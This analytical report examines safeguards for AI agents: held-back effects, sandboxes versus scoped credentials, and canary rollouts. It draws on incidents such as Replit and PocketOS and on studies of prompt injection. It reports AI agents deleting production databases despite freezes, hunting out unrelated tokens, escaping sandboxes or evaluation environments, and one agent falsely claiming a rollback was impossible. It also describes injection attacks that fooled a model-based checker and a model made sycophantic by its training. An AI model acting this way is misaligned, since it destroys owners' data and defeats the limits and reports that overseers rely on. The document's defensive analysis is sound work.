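*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) makes the broader proposal that agent systems should offer the guarantees that databases give: a task takes effect completely or not at all, its result meets stated conditions, simultaneous tasks don't interfere, and finished work survives a crash. The prototype, ACID-Agent, divides a data-analysis job into short cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. If a cycle passes validation, ACID-Agent keeps its changes. If not, it discards them and tries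 again, up to twice.

| | Where it catches effects | What makes the final decision | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | Tool calls, plus files changed by commands | Rules about the whole task, and a person where needed | 45 risky workflows |
| Atomix | Tool calls | A check that the buyer supplies | Retail tasks with faults, and 500 email trials |
| Kairos | Files and network traffic leaving a virtual machine | The operator's policy, then a model or a person | Planted instructions in simulated applications |
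| ACID-Agent | The agent's workspace | Errors, a model's confidence and a model's review | 104 data-analysis tasks |

ACID-Agent scored 74.6% on its 104 tasks, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same underlying model. In a smaller test, letting failed attempts remain in the workspace and memory cut ACID-Agent's score from 90.0% to 78.3%. These results are good evidence for validating work in stages. But the tasks involved analysing files, not making payments or sending messages, so they don't test whether the design can hold back effects outside the workspace.

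### Effects that bypass the system

Atomix protects only the calls that pass through its adapters, the pieces of code that connect it to each tool. If an agent writes a script that contacts a payment service directly, Atomix can't hold the payment. Cordon partly closes this gap by running commands in a sandbox, capturing the files they change and blocking the network by default. If a tool declares that it needs the network, Cordon restricts it to listed hosts and logs the traffic. A buyer who holds effects back therefore still needs a sandbox to stop the agent from bypassing the outbox.

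Kairos has wider coverage because requests from scripts and tools leave the virtual machine by the same route. But at that boundary it handles file paths and network destinations rather than named actions such as "refund", so a rule about refunds is harder to write.

Hempel and colleagues' main tests also didn't use that boundary. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers used an adapter to pass each tool call's name and arguments to Kairos. They measured the virtual machine separately and found a delay of about 2 milliseconds per file operation. The attack results are therefore evidence of how Kairos decides, but they don't show how well it catches an agent's own scripts.

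A permitted call can cause effects that nobody approved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The database has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically after a change, which creates an unapproved notification. The call still reports success. Their system, EffectMatch, makes the change provisionally, lists everything that the database altered, and cancels every change if the list differs from what the business approved. It won't start if it finds a route for effects that it can neither observe nor block. This suits the retailer's own database, but an outside service may not allow provisional changes. In that case, EffectMatch can only stop the agent from continuing after a mismatch.

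### Tools in the wrong class

The 300 invalid emails in the table came from a single wrong label. In separate tests of 200 runs each, *Atomix* found that other mistakes also let harmful effects through. When the adapters listed too few of the resources a tool touches, agents committed 66 conflicting changes. Listing too many only made agents wait for one another unnecessarily.

Tool makers offer little help with this. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public servers in the official registry for the Model Context Protocol. Many carry the protocol's standard labels, but these are rough hints that can't fully express, for example, whether a service can report what happened to a request after its confirmation was lost. The retailer would have to classify its own tools. With three or four tools, that would take an afternoon, but somebody would have to repeat it whenever a supplier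 changes a tool.

### Somebody has to write the final check

Holding a refund back does no good if the software then releases it without checking whether it was right. *Atomix* shows this in a test with 22 tasks whose results broke the rules. Atomix committed all 22 by itself, but none when a suitable check was installed. Without such a check, it would also commit the refund on day 45, because every step succeeds and no other agent is involved.

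EffectMatch requires the business to state the permitted result before the agent acts. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a cancelled order, business rules select the unshipped items and work out the refund amount, the payment method and the new order status. Everything else must stay the same. On twelve business tasks with approved results written in advance, EffectMatch accepted every correct run. The researchers also tried 39 combinations of task and fault, three times each, and EffectMatch rejected the wrong result every time.

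This is probably the most reliable kind of check, and it narrows the agent's role. If a program can calculate from the order date and price that no refund is due, the agent isn't needed for that decision, though it is still useful for reading the customer's email and working out which item the complaint concerns. The check helps least where the right result depends on judgement, such as whether to make an exception for a loyal customer.

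GitHub's Agentic Workflows product uses a version of held writes. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that an agent can read a project but can only stage changes to it. After the agent exits, fixed rules limit the type and number of changes and remove unwanted content. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, an AI model then looks for leaked secrets and malicious code, and no changes are released if this review fails to run. By default the reviewer is the same model that did the work, so the same planted instruction may well mislead it too. Buyers can choose another model or add ordinary security scanners.

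InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reported that in July 2026 researchers showed a planted instruction could still make such an agent reveal private data in a public comment. Posting comments was part of the agent's job, and it had permission to read private projects. GitHub's *Security Architecture* acknowledges that staging doesn't protect against wrongly assigned permissions.

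Kairos also relies on a second model for the cases its policy can't settle. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos cut the success rate of 629 planted-instruction attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When Hempel and colleagues refused every uncertain effect instead of consulting the second model, the agent completed only 42.7%. The policy provides most of the security, but the agent would be much less useful without the second model.

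That judgement can fail. When an attacker kept rewriting the instructions, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and they worked because the second model mistook the document's instructions for the user's. This matters for the retailer because "deal with the request in this email" is a task of that kind.

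ACID-Agent's check is the least suitable for refunds. It measures how confident a small model is in a decision with and without the agent's evidence, and tries again if the evidence makes too little difference. This can expose a guess, but it can't show whether the retailer permits the action. An agent may have excellent evidence that a machine leaks and still ignore the 30-day limit.

### When the agent needs a real reply

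An agent can keep working while a message is held back, but not properly if it needs the reply to decide its next step. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent negotiating for a user, which can't learn the other side's reaction without making an offer. The developer could end one transaction with the offer and start another when the reply arrives. The check before the offer would then cover everything the agent had done up to that point, but not what it did afterwards.

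Kairos makes a similar distinction. If a request only needs a confirmation, Kairos gives the agent a stand-in reply and holds the real request. If the agent needs the content of the reply, Kairos has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it. Stand-ins become a problem when later steps depend on them. In tests of open-ended tasks under attack, those that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. If Kairos later refuses an effect, it also has to tell the agent, whose conversation still contains the stand-in.

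The refund agent can wait more easily than a negotiator, because the payment and the email come at the end of its task. But the payment service may reject the refund at commit, after the agent has finished. Atomix releases irreversible effects one at a time and can't guarantee that all of them succeed. It retries a failed release a few times, then stops and records what has already gone out. The retailer should therefore release the refund before the email, so that customers don't receive an email about a refund that failed.

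## Whether a sandbox limits what valid credentials can do

An agent that finds a working payment key may be able to pay a refund that the harness is holding back, because the payment service will treat its request as genuine. People who work with agents disagree about how much a sandbox helps in that situation.

Supporters of isolation argue that it limits damage because a program can't change what it can't reach. Critics reply that agents do most damage using access they were given or could find, which a sandbox often doesn't block. After an agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, the company and its hosting provider, Railway, both drew conclusions close to the critics' view. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane wants the token system and the services themselves to enforce the limits. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix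 that*, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, argues that tokens should match the task and that destructive actions should have an undo.

### How a key works from inside a sandbox

An agent in a sandbox can do damage with a key if three conditions hold:

1. A program in the sandbox can read the key, or a proxy adds the key to the program's requests.
2. The sandbox allows the program to contact the service that accepts the key.
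3. The key permits the harmful operation.

An AI system can do damage with a valid credential if it has access to the credential, it can reach the service that accepts it, and the credential permits the harmful action. A sandbox can prevent the first two, and a narrow credential scope prevents the third. If all three hold, the service receives a valid request and carries it out, whether the request came from a laptop, a container or a microVM.

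Suppose the retailer's payment account holds $250,000. If the refund agent's key permits transfers to any bank account, a single bad task could lose all of it. If the key permits only refunds of up to $100 per order and $3,000 a day, the agent can lose at most $3,000 a day. A stronger sandbox would not reduce either loss, because it would still have to let the agent connect to the payment service to do its job.

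### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction many times, including eleven times in capital letters.

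Replit used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised. When some of its queries returned nothing, the agent ran destructive commands on the live records. A stronger sandbox around the development environment would not have prevented this, because the agent had access to the live database for its ordinary work.

Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had claimed that no rollback was possible. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which already described a rollback feature that covers database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's claim a deception but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups. A model without that documentation could easily give a confident wrong answer, so the claim is weak evidence of deliberate deception.

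The number of warnings and the details of the freeze come from Lemkin's account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that an agent in development had deleted production data. He wrote that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

Replit responded by giving each app separate development and live databases and, by default, restricting the agent to the development one. It also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without it making any. SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a freeze, and the doubt seems justified, because once the user leaves the mode, the freeze is again only an instruction that the model might not follow. Removing the agent's permission to write to the live database would enforce the freeze.

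### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, according to Crane, the following happened:

1. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for tests. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
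2. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway.
3. It had no key for this, so it searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains.
4. It sent Railway one request, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as a confession, but a model's explanation of its own action is poor evidence of why it acted. Still, the facts are consistent with the agent having confused test data with production data.

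Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands. Neither prevented the deletion, so Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". Copying the project folder before each risky command, as Yan's sandbox does, wouldn't have helped either, because the database was on Railway's computers.

Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the basic sequence. They differ on the token and the backups.

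| | Crane, during the outage | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Full authority, with no way to create a narrower one | Account-wide, though narrower types existed |
| Deletion | Immediate, with no confirmation | Immediate through the API, but reversible for 48 hours in the dashboard |
| Backups | In the same volume, and deleted with it | Hidden from the customer by the deletion, with further copies offsite |
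| Data recovered | A copy three months old | Everything |

Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right about the token. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace and a project, and a customer can restrict a project token to a single environment such as staging. Crane was therefore wrong that Railway offered no limits by environment, although Abdelwahab admits that the token page didn't make the choice obvious. But these three types limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab doesn't say they limit which operations it permits. The domain token presumably had to work in production, because customers' web addresses lead there, so a token restricted to production might still have deleted the database. Crane needed a token that could only change domains.

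Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that PocketOS let the agent operate with production-level access. That conflicts with both first-hand accounts, in which the agent found a token left on the machine. The difference matters for the dispute about isolation because a sandbox can hide a stray token but can't remove access the agent needs for its job.

Railway's documentation supports part of Crane's complaint about the backups. Its *Backups* page lists, as one of the feature's limitations, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, but doesn't say which copy Railway used to restore PocketOS. PocketOS could not reach either kind of backup by itself.

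Both sides agree that the data was recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane making contact, and that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. But the outage had begun on Friday, and much of the damage to PocketOS was done before the data was restored. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

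Other Railway customers can't count on the kind of recovery PocketOS got. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a children's science education business asked for the same help after a command deleted data inside its database. A reply called the incidents "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguards in the PocketOS case covered the deletion of a whole volume.

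Railway has since changed the API. According to its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), customers can now undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, whichever way they made it. This would have solved PocketOS's problem, since Crane noticed the loss almost at once. If the retailer took three days to notice a fault, the window would be a day too short.

A later report from the same platform suggests how much the route of a request matters. In May 2026, danniel-porto complained in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own agent had deleted a database that had no backup. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed two changes, both discarded, so neither had taken effect. Abdelwahab explains that this agent can only stage destructive changes for the user to review. If the bot was right, the staging step prevented the kind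 of loss that PocketOS suffered.

### Deleted files and a television season

Some accidents don't involve an access key. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds in September 2026. The report relies entirely on one person's Reddit post, which has since been deleted.

*«Я щось зламав»* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives more detail. The developer had asked the agent to copy some files, repair the copies and test them without touching the originals. The first ten of eleven jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test area that contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the developer's real working files. While clearing the test area, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, when it was meant to delete only about 7,300 of them. It also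 deleted the stored contents and history in the project's Git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the data to restore the files.

A sandbox handles this kind of accident well. If the operating system had let the agent write only to the test area, and the originals lay outside it, the deletions would have failed. Claude Code's own sandbox doesn't support native Windows, so the developer would have needed a container or a virtual machine containing only the copies.

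Two Tom's Hardware articles report similar failures. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a home directory for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* suggests that an automatic switch to the older Opus 4.8 may have contributed to the deletion. If so, a change by the vendor can also affect the risk to a user's files.

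The television case probably wasn't an AI accident. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, relayed a report in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. Aftonbladet relied on unnamed sources. Four days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. The raw footage survived, but the series has to be edited again and its premiere has moved to 2027.

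TV4 may have reasons to protect a production partner, but a named executive's account of an investigation is better evidence than an anonymous claim.

### Which boundary would have changed the outcome

| Case | What the agent could reach | What its credentials allowed | Separate backups | What the owner recovered | What would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The live database, shared with development | Changing and deleting live records | Rollback copies that survived | The data | A separate development database |
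| PocketOS | A stray token and Railway's API | Deleting any volume in the account | Only copies that Railway controlled | All data, after more than 30 hours | A token for domains only, or a delayed deletion |
| 48,218 files (one person's account) | Working files, through 614 pointers | The developer's own file permissions | Git's copies were lost too | Nothing from Git, which kept only file names | A sandbox limited to the test area |
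| Television edit | Nothing, according to TV4 | None, according to TV4 | The backup failed | Raw footage, but not the edit | A working backup |

PocketOS is the hardest case to classify. A sandbox that hid every file outside the project might have kept the token from the agent, although Crane doesn't say where the file containing it was. The default settings of Claude Code and Codex would probably not have helped, because they let the agent read nearly every file on the computer.

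A network allowlist might have stopped the request if it excluded Railway's API, but a developer whose staging environment runs on Railway could easily have allowed that address. The API uses the same host name for staging and production, so an allowlist that checks only host names can't tell a harmless request from one to delete the live database.

A narrower token would have worked without any of these conditions. It would also have protected PocketOS if a thief had copied the token to another machine. But the service has to offer such a token and the customer has to choose it, and neither happened here.

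Abdelwahab suggests that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and offers a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, and adding the MCP server doesn't remove an old token from a developer's disk. PocketOS's agent reached the database by going around the safer routes that Railway already had.

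Crane also wants a person to confirm every destructive operation through a step an agent can't complete, such as a text message. Approval fatigue is a smaller problem here than with ordinary permission prompts, because few companies delete a production volume more than a few times a year.

### Why published accidents give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of harmful tasks divided by the total number of tasks. Published accidents give a poor estimate of the number of harmful tasks and no estimate of the total.

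Suppose the public learns of five deleted databases in a year when agents with database access completed 10 million tasks. The rate is one deletion in 2 million tasks if every deletion becomes public, but one in 20,000 if only one in a hundred does. Nobody outside the companies knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

Many accidents probably stay private. In *Poll*, the programmer Sutter describes regularly hearing from people across companies and industries about agents that deleted production data or acted after being told not to. These reports are second-hand and uncounted, so they show only that the published list is incomplete. Companies have little incentive to announce such failures, though a founder in the middle of an outage may have a strong one. Crane's post got more than 6.8 million views.

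The list also contains errors in the other direction. The television season was reported around the world as an AI failure before TV4 denied it, and danniel-porto's database may never have disappeared. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), records the loss of all backups, but it is dated the day after Crane announced that the data was back. Anyone who counts such entries has to check each one against later accounts.

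These cases also cannot show whether sandboxed agents do less harm than others. News spreads when an agent uses a valid token to delete a database, but not when a sandbox blocks a deletion and the developer sees only an error message. Published accidents will therefore tend to make credentials look like the main problem, even if sandboxes prevent many more accidents than they miss.

### When isolation fails or has gaps

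Isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left an evaluation environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). A buyer that relies only on isolation has no further protection after such a failure, whereas a key with narrow permissions keeps those limits wherever the agent uses it.

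*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's November results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

The fall is large, and it is in the behaviour that mattered at PocketOS, where an agent used a key that nobody had given it for the task. But these percentages describe how the models behave when a way out exists, so they aren't the failure rate of a sound sandbox. They also don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because Anthropic built the scenarios to test for it. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

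Even a 3.1% rate would be too high for a company that has left a dangerous key within an agent's reach. If the agent faced 22 situations like those in the test, each with an independent 3.1% risk, the chance that it would use outside access at least once would be about 50%. A better model would lower this risk, but the company would have to delete the key to eliminate it.

### What each boundary limits

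The critics are right about access the agent needs for its work. Replit's agent had to use a database, and the refund agent has to use the payment service. No sandbox can block that access without stopping the work, so the credential's scope determines how much the agent can change. The supporters are right about everything the agent doesn't need, including the developer's other files, unknown addresses and keys left over from other jobs. A sandbox can block access to these, which narrowing the payment key would not do.

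The best starting point therefore depends on the job. For a coding agent on a developer's laptop, most of the risk comes from what is on the machine, so a sandbox that restricts reading as well as writing should come first. The refund agent has little on its machine and works mainly through outside services, so the retailer should start by limiting what the payment key can do. Neither measure would stop a wrong refund of $80 that the key permits.

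The accidents so far tend to support the critics, since Replit and PocketOS both lost data through valid access, but this is weak evidence because of how such cases become public. A controlled experiment would provide much better evidence. Researchers could give the same agent the same tasks on simulated services, including an obstacle like PocketOS's mismatched credential, while varying the strength of the sandbox, the scope of the key, and whether the agent received the key for its job or could only find it in an unrelated file. They would count the harmful operations and measure the damage.

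If supporters of sandboxing are right about most damage, stronger isolation should reduce it substantially even when the agent's job gives it credentials with broad permissions. If the critics are right, isolation should help mainly with stray credentials that the agent wasn't given for its job, while narrower permissions should reduce the damage from both kinds of credential. The second result seems more likely for agents that work through outside services, but a few well-known deletions are not enough to estimate the size of the effect.

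Companies could also publish evidence from ordinary use. A sandbox can log each file or address it refuses, and a service can log each request it rejects because the key lacks permission. Every request the service rejects is one that got past the sandbox or that the sandbox had to allow. If companies published both counts with the total number of tasks, readers could see how often the sandbox blocked a request and how often the key's permissions did.

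## Whether a small first stage reveals rare failures

The retailer can't work out from published accidents how often its own agent fails, but it can estimate this from its canary, which handles 100 of the 2,000 refund requests each day. A month without a wrong refund is good evidence against a common fault but weak evidence against a rare one.

### The chance of at least one failure

Let *p* be the chance that a task fails. If tasks are independent, the chance that *n* tasks all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

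1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of at least one failure requires this to equal 0.05, so *n* must be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when *p* is small.

| Failure rate | Tasks for a 95% chance of one failure | In the canary | At full volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days | Under 4 hours |
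| 1 in 500 (0.002) | About 1,500 | 15 days | 18 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 300 days | 15 days |

The earlier damage estimate used a rate of 1 in 500 and a fault that ran for three days. In that time, the canary has a 45% chance of producing even one wrong refund.

The calculation also works in reverse, giving an upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures. If *n* tasks pass without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The canary handles 3,000 tasks a month, so a month without failures gives a bound of 1 in 1,000. At full volume, there could still be up to two wrong refunds a day, or about 730 a year.

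Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial records no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that such a trial doesn't show the drug is free of side effects.

Somebody also has to recognise the failure. If staff check a random one in five of the canary's refunds, the canary must complete about 7,500 tasks, which takes 75 days, to give them a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1 in 500. The *n* in the 3/n bound is the number of tasks checked, not the number completed.

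*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. Comparing two versions is especially hard, because a run of 520 harmless answers is only about 1.3 times as likely from a model that fails once in 2,000 prompts as from one that fails once in 1,000. If the retailer hopes that a new prompt has halved its wrong refunds, three days without a wrong refund in the canary will be very weak evidence that it has.

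Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are useless. Deliberately provoking a fault takes far fewer trials than waiting for it to appear. In an afternoon, the retailer could send its agent 100 test requests dated day 45, while the canary might take weeks to receive that many. But this only works for faults that somebody has thought of, and a canary is mainly used to find the others.

### When a smaller stage reduces the harm

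Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guide to running reliable services, gives the usual argument for a small first stage. If a new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. The harm is proportional to the traffic exposed if engineers take about as long to detect and reverse the fault as they would at full volume. Google acknowledges that this model is simplified.

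The assumption about time is reasonable for a fault that affects 20% of requests, because 14 requests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. The assumption is often wrong for rare faults. If the refund agent wrongly refunds 1 request in 500, the number of wrong refunds depends on how the fault is discovered.

| How the retailer finds out | Wrong refunds with a 5% canary | Wrong refunds at full volume |
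|---|---|---|
| A supplier announces the fault after three days | 0.6 | 12 |
| Somebody notices a pattern after five wrong refunds | 5, over about 25 days | 5, over about 30 hours |
| Staff check 100 requests a day | 1, over about 5 days | 20, over about 5 days |

In the second row, the canary delays the five wrong refunds but doesn't prevent any of them. Staging still reduces the number of wrong refunds if the retailer needs another day to stop the agent after noticing the pattern, because that day adds 0.2 in the canary and 4 at full volume. But a retailer that ends its canary after two weeks will have made about three wrong refunds, too few for anyone to notice the pattern, and will then give the faulty agent more work.

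The third row is the best argument for a small stage when faults are rare. Staff who can check 100 requests a day can check everything the canary does, so they catch the first wrong refund. At full volume they check one request in 20, and on average the agent makes 20 wrong refunds before they find one. Finding it takes about five days in both cases, because staff check the same number of requests each day. Google's assumption therefore holds when the number of daily checks is fixed, and the harm is proportional to the size of the stage. A retailer that runs a canary without checking a larger share of the agent's work loses much of this benefit.

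### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

Staging works best against a fault that is frequent, obvious and quick to appear. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed many of its customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

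The update contained new rules that CrowdStrike's security software on each computer would use to detect attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one rule needed a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list of inputs and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule and successfully released four earlier sets, and it cited those releases among its reasons for trusting the new set. But the earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it and the releases didn't test the faulty step. Four successful trials of that step would have ruled out only failure rates above about 53%.

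A very small first stage would have exposed the fault. If the update had crashed only half the computers that received it, a first stage of ten computers would have had a 99.9% chance of producing at least one crash. Even a first stage of 1% of customers' computers, with the same 78-minute response, would have affected about 85,000 devices instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. It didn't do this for updates to its detection rules, which it treated as configuration rather than code. A company makes a similar mistake if it stages new versions of an agent's software but sends prompt changes to every customer at once.

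Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many others needed manual repair. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the Windows computers running the software were online again. Staging would have limited the damage much more than a faster withdrawal, because the update reached millions of machines within 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the software check the length of the list before reading it. It also began sending new rules to a canary first, then to successively larger groups, collecting data before each expansion. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that customers can now set separate schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or keep a system on a particular version of the rules. The software can also detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode by itself. The post doesn't give the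 number of faulty updates that the new stages have caught, but even a single test computer would probably have revealed the fault in July 2024.

### Why a clean first stage can mislead

The 3/n bound assumes that tasks are independent, that they resemble later work, and that failures become visible in time. A canary for an AI agent often violates these assumptions.

Tasks may share a cause of failure. The retailer's double refund happened because a confirmation from the payment service arrived late. Suppose the service has a slow spell about once every two months. A month-long canary then has only about a 40% chance of including one, and handling more requests during that month wouldn't raise that chance. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns that treating several test cases from one user session as independent understates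 the uncertainty. Shared causes can also make a fault easier to find. If an update breaks the date check completely, the first late return will reveal it.

Early users may differ from later ones. If the retailer starts with employees' own orders, it will probably see few dishonest claims and few customers writing in a second language. Random selection avoids this problem but still leaves small groups with little data. If 2% of requests concern overseas orders, a clean month includes about 60 of them, so the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is 5%, compared with 0.1% for all requests together. Google points out that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, which a small canary may never produce.

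Some harm takes longer to appear than the canary lasts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the retailer finds improper refunds only when it reconciles its accounts each month, a two-week canary that ends before the reconciliation could have a perfect record because nobody has checked the refunds yet.

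An attacker may deliberately stay inactive until a system has passed its assessment, and Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a clean assessment can't rule this out. Somebody who discovers wording that fools the refund agent has good reason to save it until the agent can issue refunds of more than $100. The retailer should therefore keep checking refunds after the canary ends and keep the power to reduce the agent's permissions.

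A clean canary still has some value, but the retailer should calculate the bound separately for each kind of failure, using only the tasks in which that failure could have occurred and somebody would have noticed it. For some failures, the number of such tasks will be close to zero even after thousands of successful refunds.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tried a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, on a small group first and still released it. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

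OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally looked good in offline evaluations, which test a model before users receive it. Before the launch, OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI hadn't specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and it didn't measure sycophancy in any of the tests it used to decide whether to launch the update. It launched the update on the basis of the favourable numbers despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

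The release and reversal took most of a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

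The failure seems to have been common enough for a small trial to reveal. It was a general change in the model's behaviour, so the trial's users probably encountered it often. The trial failed to reveal it because the main measurements, such as thumbs-up ratings, could improve when the model flattered people. Adding more users would have made these measurements more precise without correcting that flaw.

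The update also combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including a new training signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have caused the problem. A company that tests each change separately still needs to test them together before release.

A slower rollout would probably have exposed fewer people, but it is less clear that it would have stopped the update, since the first small trial had already given a favourable result. There were far fewer expert testers, but they had better evidence on this point because they judged the behaviour itself rather than how much users liked it.

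OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also proposed an optional early trial for users willing to give detailed feedback. These measures are sensible, but a test for sycophancy won't necessarily find the next unwanted change in behaviour.

The retailer would run the same risk if it judged its canary by customer satisfaction, because a customer who receives $400 on day 45 will probably give the service a high rating. A manager should take an experienced employee's unease seriously even if the ratings rise.

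### A simulation with a biased evaluator

Lonkar simulated a similar problem, in which agents propose changes to their own prompts, tools or memory, and a company must decide when to adopt these changes if its evaluator scores them too favourably.

Each simulated campaign contained ten proposed updates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. A good update raised the agent's true performance by 0.25 on the simulation's scale, and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. A company was supposed to adopt an update only if it improved performance by at least 0.05.

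The naive rule allowed for random variation in the evaluator's scores but assumed that they were right on average. The stricter rule also compared the evaluator with a trusted reference on a separate set of samples to estimate how far its scores might be too high, then subtracted a cautious allowance for that error. Lonkar ran 3,000 campaigns for each combination of bias and sample size.

| Evaluator's bias | Samples in each set | Campaigns with a harmful update, naive rule | Campaigns with a harmful update, stricter rule | Good updates accepted by the stricter rule |
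|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | 5,000 | 2,997 | 0 | 65.7% |
| 0.25 | 20,000 | 2,997 | 0 | 100% |

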